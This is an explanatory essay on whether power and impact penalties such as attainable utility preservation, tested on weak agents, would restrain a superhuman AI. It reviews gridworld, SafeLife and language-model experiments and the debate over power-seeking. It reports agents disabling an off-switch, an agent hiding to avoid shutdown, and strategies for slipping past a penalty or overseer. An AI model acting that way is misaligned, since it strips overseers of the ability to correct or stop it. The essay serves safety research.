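# Does a penalty that restrains a human-level AI tell us whether it would restrain a superintelligence?

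## Penalties on impact and power, and the levels of capability

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's action changes the world or what can be achieved in it. A power penalty is an impact penalty that measures only the agent's gain in ability to achieve goals. Researchers proposed both as safeguards against badly written instructions. People who give a machine a written goal nearly always leave something out, and a machine that pursues that goal very effectively can do great damage as a result. The Alignment Forum's entry *low impact* illustrates the danger with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. An agent under a working penalty would fill the cauldron and disturb as little else as possible.

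Suppose a manufacturer trains an agent to raise the output of one paperclip factory, and adds a power penalty to its reward. The engineers test the agent for a year, and it passes every test. It retimes the machines and reorders the wire deliveries, but it does not buy other factories or copy itself onto other computers, and it lets the engineers switch it off whenever they like. The manufacturer then trains a successor with the same reward and the same penalty, and the successor plans far better than any human. The first agent's record is some evidence, since the penalty could have failed and did not. But the engineers could run those tests only because, if the penalty had failed, they could have switched the agent off and corrected the formula. They may not get that chance with the successor. Whether, and how strongly, the first agent's record supports trusting the second depends first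 on what the penalty measures.

### From reward to penalty

In this field, an agent is a system that observes its situation, called the state *s*, and chooses an action *a*. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number R(s, a) given by a rule the designers wrote. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and training or planning searches for a policy that yields as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor just below 1 usually makes later reward count for somewhat less than earlier reward.

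Attainable utility is the expected total reward that an agent could obtain from a given state if it acted as well as possible for a given goal. It measures what the agent is able to do, whether or not the agent does it. A locksmith who could open every door in the street has a high attainable utility for the goal of getting into houses, even if he never breaks into one. Suppose a goal gives one point at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that can collect the point forever has an attainable utility of 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. If it must first spend three steps getting to where it can collect points, its attainable utility is about 7.3.

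Measuring a change also requires a baseline, the course of events that the designers compare the agent's action against. The baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, built a family of penalties out of these pieces and named it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. In the form he gave it in 2020, the agent's reward is:

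R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / Q_aux(s, inaction)) × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, inaction)|

R(s, a) is the reward for the task, which in the factory would be making paperclips. Q_aux is the attainable utility for an auxiliary goal, which nobody asks the agent to pursue and which is used only for measurement. Q_aux(s, a) is its value if the agent takes the action and then does as well as it can at the auxiliary goal, and Q_aux(s, inaction) is its value if the agent does nothing for one step before doing so. The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so the formula penalizes a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. Dividing by Q_aux(s, inaction) turns the difference into a proportion. This is necessary because the units of a reward are arbitrary, and with the division, multiplying the auxiliary reward by a thousand leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty strength, λ, sets how heavily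 that proportion weighs against the task reward, and choosing it for an agent stronger than any yet tested is a separate problem.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, doing nothing earns 0, λ is 0.5, and the auxiliary attainable utility is 10 after inaction and 7 after the action. The change is three tenths of the baseline value, so the penalty is half of that, 0.15. The net reward is 0.85, and the agent acts. Suppose another action also earns 1 but gives the agent control of many more machines, raising its auxiliary attainable utility to 40. The change is now three times the baseline value, so the penalty is 1.5 and the net reward is −0.5. The agent does better by doing nothing. As long as the auxiliary reward is never negative, the penalty for losing ability cannot exceed λ, because an agent cannot lose more ability than it has, but the penalty for gaining ability can be several times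 λ. The formula therefore gives the largest penalties to the kind of action that people fear most from a capable agent, at least when the auxiliary goal registers the gain.

It is not obvious what the auxiliary goal should be. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used a set of goals, thirty by default, drawn at random and so carrying no information about what the designers wanted. The reasoning was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A person out hiking, for example, is further from both the airport and the woodworking bench. In the plainest case, which Turner gave on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent that dies can no longer achieve any goal. So an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one, if the designers later work out what that is and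 install it. Turner added that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why this held, and that he wrote his later work on power-seeking partly to find one.

Penalizing gains in ability as well as losses needs a defence, because it seems good for an agent to get better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues defended it with the case of an agent that expects its designers to shut it down. If the agent hid somewhere in the factory, it would be much more able to achieve almost any goal than if it were switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding, and the designers would then be unable to correct it.

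### Where the penalties came from

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had set out the general form as a utility function U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R the impact and μ the weight on impact. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever turns the AI on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it. Impact is then the difference between the expected future if the signal arrives and the expected future if it does not. For one version of R, they proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would be based on the largest change the AI causes in the probability of any combination of their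 values.

Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind from the start. A weak AI told to filter spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could follow the same instruction by shutting down the internet. Without a penalty, we can therefore learn almost nothing about the goal from the weak system's good behaviour, because that system could not have pursued the goal in the harmful way. The penalty was meant to stop systems that could. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded in a footnote, however, that an extremely powerful AI might gain control of the world and set all the chosen quantities to whatever values it liked, so their measure had to catch the AI before it gained that control.

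Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind split such penalties into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since both are irreversible. They replaced it with relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, which gives a larger penalty for a hundred vases than for one. They preferred a penalty to a flat prohibition because an agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a few extra steps, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a penalty of the right size, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few steps does not outweigh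 the penalty for breaking the vase.

The choice of baseline also produced odd behaviour. If designers compare the present with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi on a conveyor belt, because the meal is an irreversible change. If they instead compare it with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back afterwards, because the vase broke in that other world. Turner and colleagues' remedy was the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with not acting now at every step, so that the penalty counts each change once. The formula above uses this baseline.

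This baseline also has a fault, which Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Turner on AXRP, using an example from Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will blow in and wreck the room unless the agent closes the door. But once the door is open, "doing nothing" means letting the wind in, so closing the door counts as an impact. Turner replied that he did not yet know how to avoid this result while keeping the baseline's advantages.

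Krakovna and colleagues noted that AUP generalises relative reachability by using goals where the older measure used states. Its appeal for very capable agents, though, came more from the fact that a penalty on power needs no list of forbidden harms and no theory of human values. Armstrong and Levinstein described the standard alternative, which is to add safety clauses to the agent's goal, forbidding it to kill or imprison anyone, or to cause a loss of happiness or free will. A more powerful AI has more ways to influence the world and so needs a longer list, which means the list must be most complete where its designers understand least. The AUP formula is the same whether the agent makes paperclips or looks for cancer drugs, and whether it is weak or strong. If the penalty works, people can still switch the agent off and think again. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking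 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accordingly treats limited impact as something to aim for in the absence of a full solution to aligning AI with human interests.

The same formula may not always have the same effect. Turner himself had lost some of his enthusiasm by the time of the 2021 interview. He expected that even with perfect control over how much impact an AI was permitted, competing firms would be tempted to raise the limit until one of them raised it too far. He also thought the approach did not address inner alignment, which is whether a trained system comes to pursue the objective it was trained on at all.

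### Sub-human, human-level, superintelligent

The definitions of capability that are useful for assessing a penalty concern planning. A sub-human agent is worse than a skilled person at planning relevant to the penalty. A human-level agent is about as good as a skilled person at this planning, and people can still correct the agent. A superintelligent agent greatly exceeds the best people in almost every domain.

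Other authors define the levels differently. A widely used scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), ranks systems against skilled adults. It calls a system "competent" from the 50th percentile, "expert" from the 90th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms every human. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets the threshold for superintelligence higher, at a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The difference matters for a penalty because a team of specialists with time and money might find the flaw in a plan that none of them could have devised alone. People may therefore still be able to correct an agent that outperforms any individual for a while, but probably not one that outperforms whole organisations. However, Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be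 omnipotent, so a penalty need not withstand every imaginable feat.

It is uncertain how soon a successor might cross that distance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, rounding down the product of yearly gains in hardware (about 1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). They leave open whether ability will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as a result. The manufacturer in the example could therefore have a slightly better planner next year, or a far more capable one.

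Real systems are more capable at some tasks than at others, but all these terms suggest that each system has a single level. Morris and colleagues partly allowed for this by separating narrow from general ability; the Go program AlphaGo ranks high on their scale, but only at Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought a two-way split too coarse. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed grades of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent masters.

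The results of 2026 support them. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of a kind that lets an ordinary user gain administrator privileges. The figure comes from OpenAI, the system's developer, but even a fraction of that number would be more than any one specialist could manage in a comparable time. Yet *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots still do worse than people at routine housework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) claims parity with humans only for particular types of task, on the tests designed for them.

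AI capabilities are also uneven across cognitive tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which 758 consultants worked with a language model. They did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. Agents also do better on short tasks than on long ones. A new model can sometimes do what the previous one could not, so any finding that a model can't do something should be retested with each new model.

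"Human-level" means little in a discussion of penalties unless we specify the ability. Skill at folding laundry has no bearing on whether an agent can get round a power penalty. The relevant abilities include foreseeing the distant effects of an action, spotting a gap between a rule and its purpose, writing software that acts on its own, influencing the people in charge, and keeping to a plan for weeks. A system that cannot clear a table but can find a thousand security holes in an operating system may already be well past human level at spotting such gaps. If a penalty restrains that system, it has passed a harder test than the label "sub-human" suggests. The opposite case is more worrying. An agent may prove theorems that professional mathematicians cannot, yet lose track of any task that lasts a month. If getting round the penalty requires a month-long plan, this agent will behave well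 whether or not the penalty is sound, so its good behaviour is no evidence that the penalty would restrain a successor that can keep to such a plan.

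## What it means for a penalty to work, and what tests have shown

After the AI has behaved well through a year of tests, the engineers at the paperclip factory might well report that the power penalty works. They could mean any of four things, and the tests support some of these more strongly than others.

The engineers might mean that even an agent that found the best possible policy under the penalised reward would do no serious harm. The factory agent gives no direct evidence of this, because it found only the best policy it was capable of finding. We can get direct evidence only in toy worlds small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly.

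People who say a penalty works might also mean that the computed penalty rises and falls with the agent's real power. Testing a weak agent does check this directly, but only for the actions the agent tries. If it never thinks of bribing a supplier, the test won't show how large the penalty for a bribe would be.

Training may have produced a system that acts on the penalised reward, or one with a simpler habit, such as never placing a large order, that happened to score well in this factory. Engineers can tell the two apart if they vary the situation enough, but only for the system they are testing. Its successor comes out of a different training run and may have different habits.

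Finally, the engineers may mean only that they chose the right penalty strength, high enough to deter power grabs and low enough that the agent still makes paperclips. A year of tests nearly settles this for one agent in one factory. The tests don't show what strength a successor would need if it could earn far more reward from a harmful plan.

The case for trusting the successor depends on all four claims being true, and an experiment can confirm one without testing the others.

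### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in 2019 on gridworlds, which are small boards with a few dozen possible states. The agent could move one square at a time or stay put, and each game lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for finishing its task, and the experimenters secretly subtracted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect.

There were five games. In the first, the shortest path to the goal pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. In the second, the shortest path ran into a pacing human. The third had an off-switch that would end the game unless the agent disabled it within two steps. The fourth was the game with the vase on the conveyor belt, where the side effect was putting the vase back after saving it. In the fifth, the agent could interfere with a pallet on its way to a person.

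The experimenters compared seven agents. Two learned by trial and error, one with no penalty and one with AUP, and each kept a table estimating the future reward of every action in every state. The other five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board, and each had a different penalty: AUP, relative reachability or one of three altered versions of AUP. The AUP agents used a penalty strength of 0.67.

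The agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, ran into the human and disabled the off-switch. The planning agent with the full AUP penalty avoided all five side effects, while relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase. Changing any of three parts of the AUP penalty made the agent fail at least one test. When the penalty covered only losses of ability, the agent disabled the off-switch. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent disabled the switch and also stopped the pallet. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

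The AUP agent that learned by trial and error also disabled the off-switch, because the penalty for doing so was too small to deter it. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch at once, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so Turner and colleagues calculate its attainable utility as 249. The difference of 1 is about 0.4 percent of the baseline value, so a penalty strength of 0.67 takes less than 0.003 off a reward of 1. The planning agent instead compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for the full nine steps, by which time it would be off and unable to achieve anything, so the difference was about 250.

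In this case the computed penalty did not track the real power of an agent far below human level, and a simple test exposed the fault. This supports testing weak agents, since some faults in a formula do not depend on the agent's intelligence. The 2020 formula given earlier uses the same faulty comparison, with a single step of inaction.

Raising the penalty strength, λ, did not solve the problem. The trial-and-error agent left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, and then it never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ended the game, which reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero and so incurred a penalty of λ. The net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1.

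The planning agents had a perfect model and needed to plan only nine steps ahead, so a superintelligence could not have planned better. The board limits the experiment because it has no suppliers to bribe and nobody to persuade. The gridworlds therefore give fairly direct evidence that the best policy under the penalty is safe, but only in worlds where an agent has almost nothing to gain by being dangerous. They also lend some support to the assumption that abilities are correlated across goals, since five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate.

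### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Simple patterns can grow into chaos, so a careless agent can set off changes that spread across the grid long after it has moved on. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments like this one.

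*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested agents on boards with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells and could move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. Depending on the task, it earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward. The experimenters measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to this score.

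The experimenters had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. They did this because random auxiliary goals like those used in the gridworlds would have taken far too long to learn on boards this size. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how much of the auxiliary reward the agent could attain from each situation. Training with the penalty began only after that, and the penalty strength rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

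One comparison agent learned the task with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no penalty. Another used PPO with a simple penalty on any difference between the current board and the starting board. The results below compare AUP with the agent that had no penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Equal or slightly higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
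| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

On the last and hardest of the four tasks, the penalised agent earned more reward and did less than half the damage. The simple penalty failed there because the board kept changing by itself, and the agent under that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. But the simple penalty prevented side effects better than AUP in the red-cell task and on the boards with more green cells, where little changed unless the agent changed it.

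The most impressive figure in the table depends on the test conditions. Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings on the first task alone. In a wider comparison, they ran the default settings again on the same kind of board, and just over half of the side effects remained. They noted that performance seemed sensitive to which boards the computer happened to generate. In the main comparison, they evaluated each agent on the boards it had trained on. In the wider one, side effects tended to rise with the number of training boards, but the worst AUP setting still produced fewer than the unpenalised agent at every number of boards they tried.

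Several results bear on whether the penalty measured what it was meant to measure. With an auxiliary goal made from a random formula, without the compressing network, the penalty removed about half of the side effects on the hardest task but few on the others. One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked worse. This surprised the experimenters because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. They suspected that the networks sometimes learned auxiliary attainable utility badly, which would make the penalty noisy. A more capable agent might learn it better, so in this respect tests on weak agents could understate how well a penalty would work on strong ones.

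It is also unclear why the penalised agents behaved as they did. They often learned the task faster than the unpenalised agent, and Turner and colleagues conjectured that the penalty was acting partly as a hint that guided learning. If so, some of the improvement may have had little to do with an aversion to changes in ability. The agent became more cautious at a penalty strength of 0.5 and stopped moving at still higher values.

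These agents were far below human level. They were small networks that learned one type of puzzle over about five million steps, and they could not form a plan involving anything outside the board. SafeLife also has no off-switch and no overseer, so the study tested whether a penalty prevents accidental damage and provided almost no evidence about whether it limits an agent's power over people. Turner and colleagues warned that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

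### Tests on language models

Tests on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools, would be much more informative because these agents can reason about people, money and computer networks. Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 tests an impact or power penalty on them, and apparently none of it trains a language model on a penalty for attainable utility.

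The closest is a method that Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted from AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. At each step, a strong agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences. Overseers, which may be smaller models, score the same actions on matters such as safety or whether they change more than the task requires. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A program then subtracts λ times the penalty from the agent's score for each action and chooses the action with the highest result.

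Overman and Bayati also have the program adjust the penalty strength, λ, as it runs. After each action, the program measures any harm as a loss between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm that users will tolerate and η sets the step size. If α is 0.05, one full failure raises λ by as much as nineteen safe actions lower it. They prove that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had set up to be malicious. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations and preserved the agent's reward.

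The software result is encouraging because the overseers were weaker than the agent they restrained. The program also subtracts the penalty when it selects an action, so the penalty applies whether or not the agent has learned to care about it. But the experiment used the overseers' scores in place of attainable utility, so it cannot show whether attainable utility tracks power. A harmful action that every overseer scores the same as the default would receive no penalty. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a system that destroys something irreplaceable once in ten thousand actions may stay well within its target, and adjusting λ afterwards would be too late.

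Other researchers have measured how language models behave when no penalty is added. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) examines how readily agents pursue instrumental behaviours, which are useful as means to other goals. *PropensityBench* (2025) raises the pressure on an agent through nine levels, so that a deadline that starts more than six months away ends up less than an hour away. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares models' preferences among outcomes with how much power each outcome would give an AI. Larger models were strongly averse to power gained by coercion, while a moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with scale. The paper describes this work as preliminary, and a model's preferences over described outcomes may differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

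Engineers who deploy such agents mostly rely on guards outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions one system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse and another that gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. Such guards are built for the same reason as impact penalties, but they prohibit actions outright, so they provide no evidence about how an agent trades reward against a penalty.

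### Is an agent with little power safe?

A penalty that keeps an agent's power low makes the agent safe only if serious harm requires power. Turner supports this premise with the catastrophic convergence conjecture: the best policies for goals that conflict with ours tend to be catastrophic because they involve gaining power. For example, an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to take power from people even if it isn't hostile to them, because they control metal, land and the off-switch.

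The conjecture rests on two simpler claims. The first is that people can still obtain much of what they value as long as they keep control of the future. The second is that an agent would realistically take that control away only to serve its own goal better. Turner acknowledged exceptions. An agent whose goal was to hurt people would be dangerous for another reason, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking control. He also set aside the harm that might come from many people deploying many such agents.

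Turner's wording is ambiguous, as a reader pointed out in the Alignment Forum discussion *Human values are complicated and fragile*. It suggests that most conflicting goals lead to catastrophe, but he meant that when the best policy for a goal is catastrophic, it is usually because the policy seeks power. A designer of penalties needs only this narrower claim. If most catastrophes result from gaining power, blocking that gain prevents most of them, however common dangerous goals are.

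"Power" must then mean something that a designer can measure. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can choose among. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer one position to another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. This supports the idea that power is useful for most goals. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, no ranking of every position by power can predict what it will choose.

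His proof uses a choice between two positions, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth prefers the first position, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position, because it gives a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three.

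The same choice is also a problem for the AUP formula. Suppose that inaction leaves all four outcomes equally likely. If the auxiliary goal is to avoid one bad outcome, its attainable utility after inaction is 3/4. The power to rule out an outcome raises this by a third, to 1, while the power to boost an outcome raises it by only a ninth, to 5/6. If the auxiliary goal is instead to reach one good outcome, its attainable utility after inaction is 1/4. The power to rule out an outcome raises this by a third, to 1/3, while the power to boost an outcome doubles it, to 1/2. So the penalty for the boosting power is a third of the penalty for the ruling-out power under the first goal, but three times as large under the second. Designers can average over many auxiliary goals, but the average still depends on which goals they include.

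Tarsney thinks that the idea of power-seeking predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, so nearly every agent would prefer this one unless reaching it meant giving up a lot or the agent's prospects were already excellent. By the same reasoning, a penalty based on almost any sensible auxiliary goal would detect a gain that large. This favours the penalty in the cases that matter most. But power is hardest to rank for weak agents, which never have such an opportunity. A test on them may succeed or fail depending on whether the auxiliary goal happens to pick out the right small gains, so neither result settles how the penalty would treat an attempt to take over.

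The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such attempts are likely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that the agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

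Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they took every way of shuffling a goal's rewards among the possible states of the world, and showed that at least as many of these arrangements favour moving to where more options remain open as favour the reverse. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state for ever, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. The theorems now imply that most arrangements favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would do so, there is an easy cure for the danger. If it would instead see that Dreamland is little different from being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

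Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, and that shuffled versions of those goals may not be ones it could easily have had. Someone who helps an old lady across the road did not come close to wanting to rob her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help. He argues that training also selects goals non-randomly. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges of this general kind and applied them to another formal model as well.

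These criticisms seriously weaken the broad reading of the conjecture, on which most conflicting goals lead to catastrophe. Turner had already noted that the theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds that the agent can observe completely. Thorstad's evidence that actual training produces decent goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would act. His argument barely affects the narrower reading, which concerns how catastrophe would come about, not how often. If he is right, though, many agents would not seek power even without a penalty, so we would learn less about the penalty from their restraint.

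### Reward is not necessarily the goal

Turner later added a warning to his essays on impact. He had written as though a reward function specified the agent's goal, and he came to regard this as a serious misconception. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening the computations that produce high-reward actions and weakening those that produce low-reward ones. The trained system need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

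For the factory, the warning means that a power penalty does not automatically produce an agent that wants to avoid power. Suppose that during training the only ways to gain much power were to buy machines and to copy files to other computers. The penalty would discourage both, and the agent might learn to avoid only those two actions. It would pass the engineers' tests. But a successor that could gain power in a new way, such as by persuading the factory's owner to put it in charge of purchasing, might have no reason to hold back, even though the formula would have correctly given that step a large penalty.

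Much of the worry about superintelligent agents is that they will search for plans that score well on the penalised reward and cause harm anyway. An agent that has learned a habit of modest behaviour and does not care about the reward itself has no motive to search for such plans, so the warning is also partly reassuring. However, a designer cannot assume either this favourable outcome or the unfavourable one.

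Some researchers still think it is worth asking what the best policy under a reward would do, partly because some training methods provably reach that policy in the long run. Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that the simple table-based method would eventually learn the correct values under the AUP reward, assuming a finite world that the agent explores without end. Nobody trains large neural networks under those conditions, so what a trained system does is still a separate question from what the best policy does.

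### Turner's estimates

In 2020 Turner published a 65% probability that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for sub-human agents across an extremely wide class of real-world tasks. He gave a 25% probability that catastrophe avoidance has a simple closed-form solution, meaning a short formula that would make the stated objective safe even if an agent pursued it as well as possible.

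The drop from 65% to 25% may not come from the move from weak agents to strong ones, because the two statements also differ in other ways. The 65% statement is about side effects, which may be as minor as a broken vase, and it allows any version of AUP, however complicated. The 25% statement is about catastrophe, and it requires a simple formula, though not necessarily an AUP formula. A person could therefore hold both estimates and still believe that capability makes no difference.

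Turner gave the catastrophic convergence conjecture a probability of 70%. Assuming it is true, he gave 85% to the claim that AUP as a concept, an agent that pursues its goal without gaining power, would prevent catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a probability of at least about 60% that the concept is sound. He gave only 25% to a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe, so he apparently had considerably more confidence in the idea of restraining power than in anyone's ability to express it in a simple formula.

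He also put 65% on the view that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalising gains in its ability to achieve other goals. The gridworld and SafeLife experiments both used other goals, so they succeeded with a different formula from the one he thought more promising for a superintelligence.

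## How far a successful test should raise confidence

Suppose the engineers at the paperclip factory have settled on one formula, and the human-level agent has passed every test under it. They want to know how much more they should trust the same formula to restrain the successor. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, illustrates this problem with two barrels. If someone draws balls at random from Barrel A and all are black, there is a statistical guarantee, up to a stated chance of error, that most of the balls in Barrel A are black. The guarantee holds only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and it does not cover Barrel B.

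Draws from Barrel A can still be evidence about Barrel B if the barrels are similar. If the same shop filled both on the same morning, a run of black balls from A is a good reason to expect black balls from B, although no theorem gives the odds. Any two barrels differ in some way, so a difference alone is not a reason for doubt. In Arbital's example, physicists who measured the mass of the electron before 1 January 2017 kept using the same value afterwards because they had no reason to think the date mattered. Someone who distrusts a test on a weaker agent therefore needs a specific reason to think capability matters. The main reason given is that a more capable agent chooses from a wider range of plans.

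The opposite view is that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should ensure that an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. Arbital answers that the mathematics of sampling can't settle the matter for either side. The answer depends instead on whether good behaviour is likely to carry over from a weaker to a stronger form of the same system, given the ways people might plausibly build it.

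John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that the strength of an inductive argument depends partly on the number of instances and partly on how they resemble and differ from one another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains. The two factory agents have the same formula, task and training method, but they differ in how many plans they can think of, how far ahead they can see and how well they understand the engineers. If the formula restrained the first agent, the restraint should carry over to its successor. If the first agent held back only because it never thought of a better plan, its restraint depended on a limitation the successor will not share.

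Repeating one test a thousand times adds instances but no variety. If the engineers change the task, the machines and the people in charge, and the agent stays restrained throughout, its restraint probably doesn't depend on any of those things. Greater capability is the one difference they can't introduce this way, because they have only the current agent to test.

### Three kinds of robustness to scale

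The researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished three ways in which a safety method can depend on how capable an agent is.

A method is robust to scaling up if it keeps working no matter how capable the agent becomes. Garrabrant suggested checking this by asking what would happen if the agent got the highest possible score on its objective. A power penalty fails the check if the highest-scoring plan gives the agent control of the factory's suppliers while the formula registers almost no change.

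A method is robust to scaling down if it still works, or at least fails harmlessly, when the agent is less capable than the designers assumed. If an AUP agent can't foresee that a crate pushed into a corner will stay there for good, it will compute too small a penalty for pushing it.

A method is robust to relative scale if it doesn't require the parts of a system to be about equally capable. In SafeLife, one network chose the actions and another estimated attainable utility. If engineers made only the first network much larger, it might learn to favour actions whose effect on power the second underestimates. In Overman and Bayati's experiment, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent, which is evidence that their method tolerates one such gap in capability.

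Garrabrant did not insist that every proposal be robust in all these ways. He thought people might have to rely on less robust systems and take care not to push them too far, but should at least know they are doing so. A penalty could still be very useful below its break point, the level of capability at which it stops working. However, engineers cannot tell where the break point is from tests below it.

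### Repeating a test at one level

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Before testing, the engineers assign a probability of 0.2 that their penalty works at every capability level, 0.5 that it works now but will fail later, and 0.3 that it doesn't work at all. A penalty that works now is certain to pass the test, while one that doesn't work has a 0.1 chance of passing by luck.

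The engineers use Bayes' theorem to find the new probabilities. They multiply each starting probability by the chance of a pass under that hypothesis, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.03. These add up to 0.73, the overall chance of a pass. The engineers then divide each product by 0.73 so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes | Limit |
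|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust at every level | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.286 |
| Works now, breaks later | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Does not work | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0 |

One successful test raises confidence that the penalty works at this level from 0.70 to 0.96, but it raises confidence that the penalty is robust only from 0.20 to 0.27. Repeating the test at this level can't raise that second figure above 0.286, however often the engineers do it.

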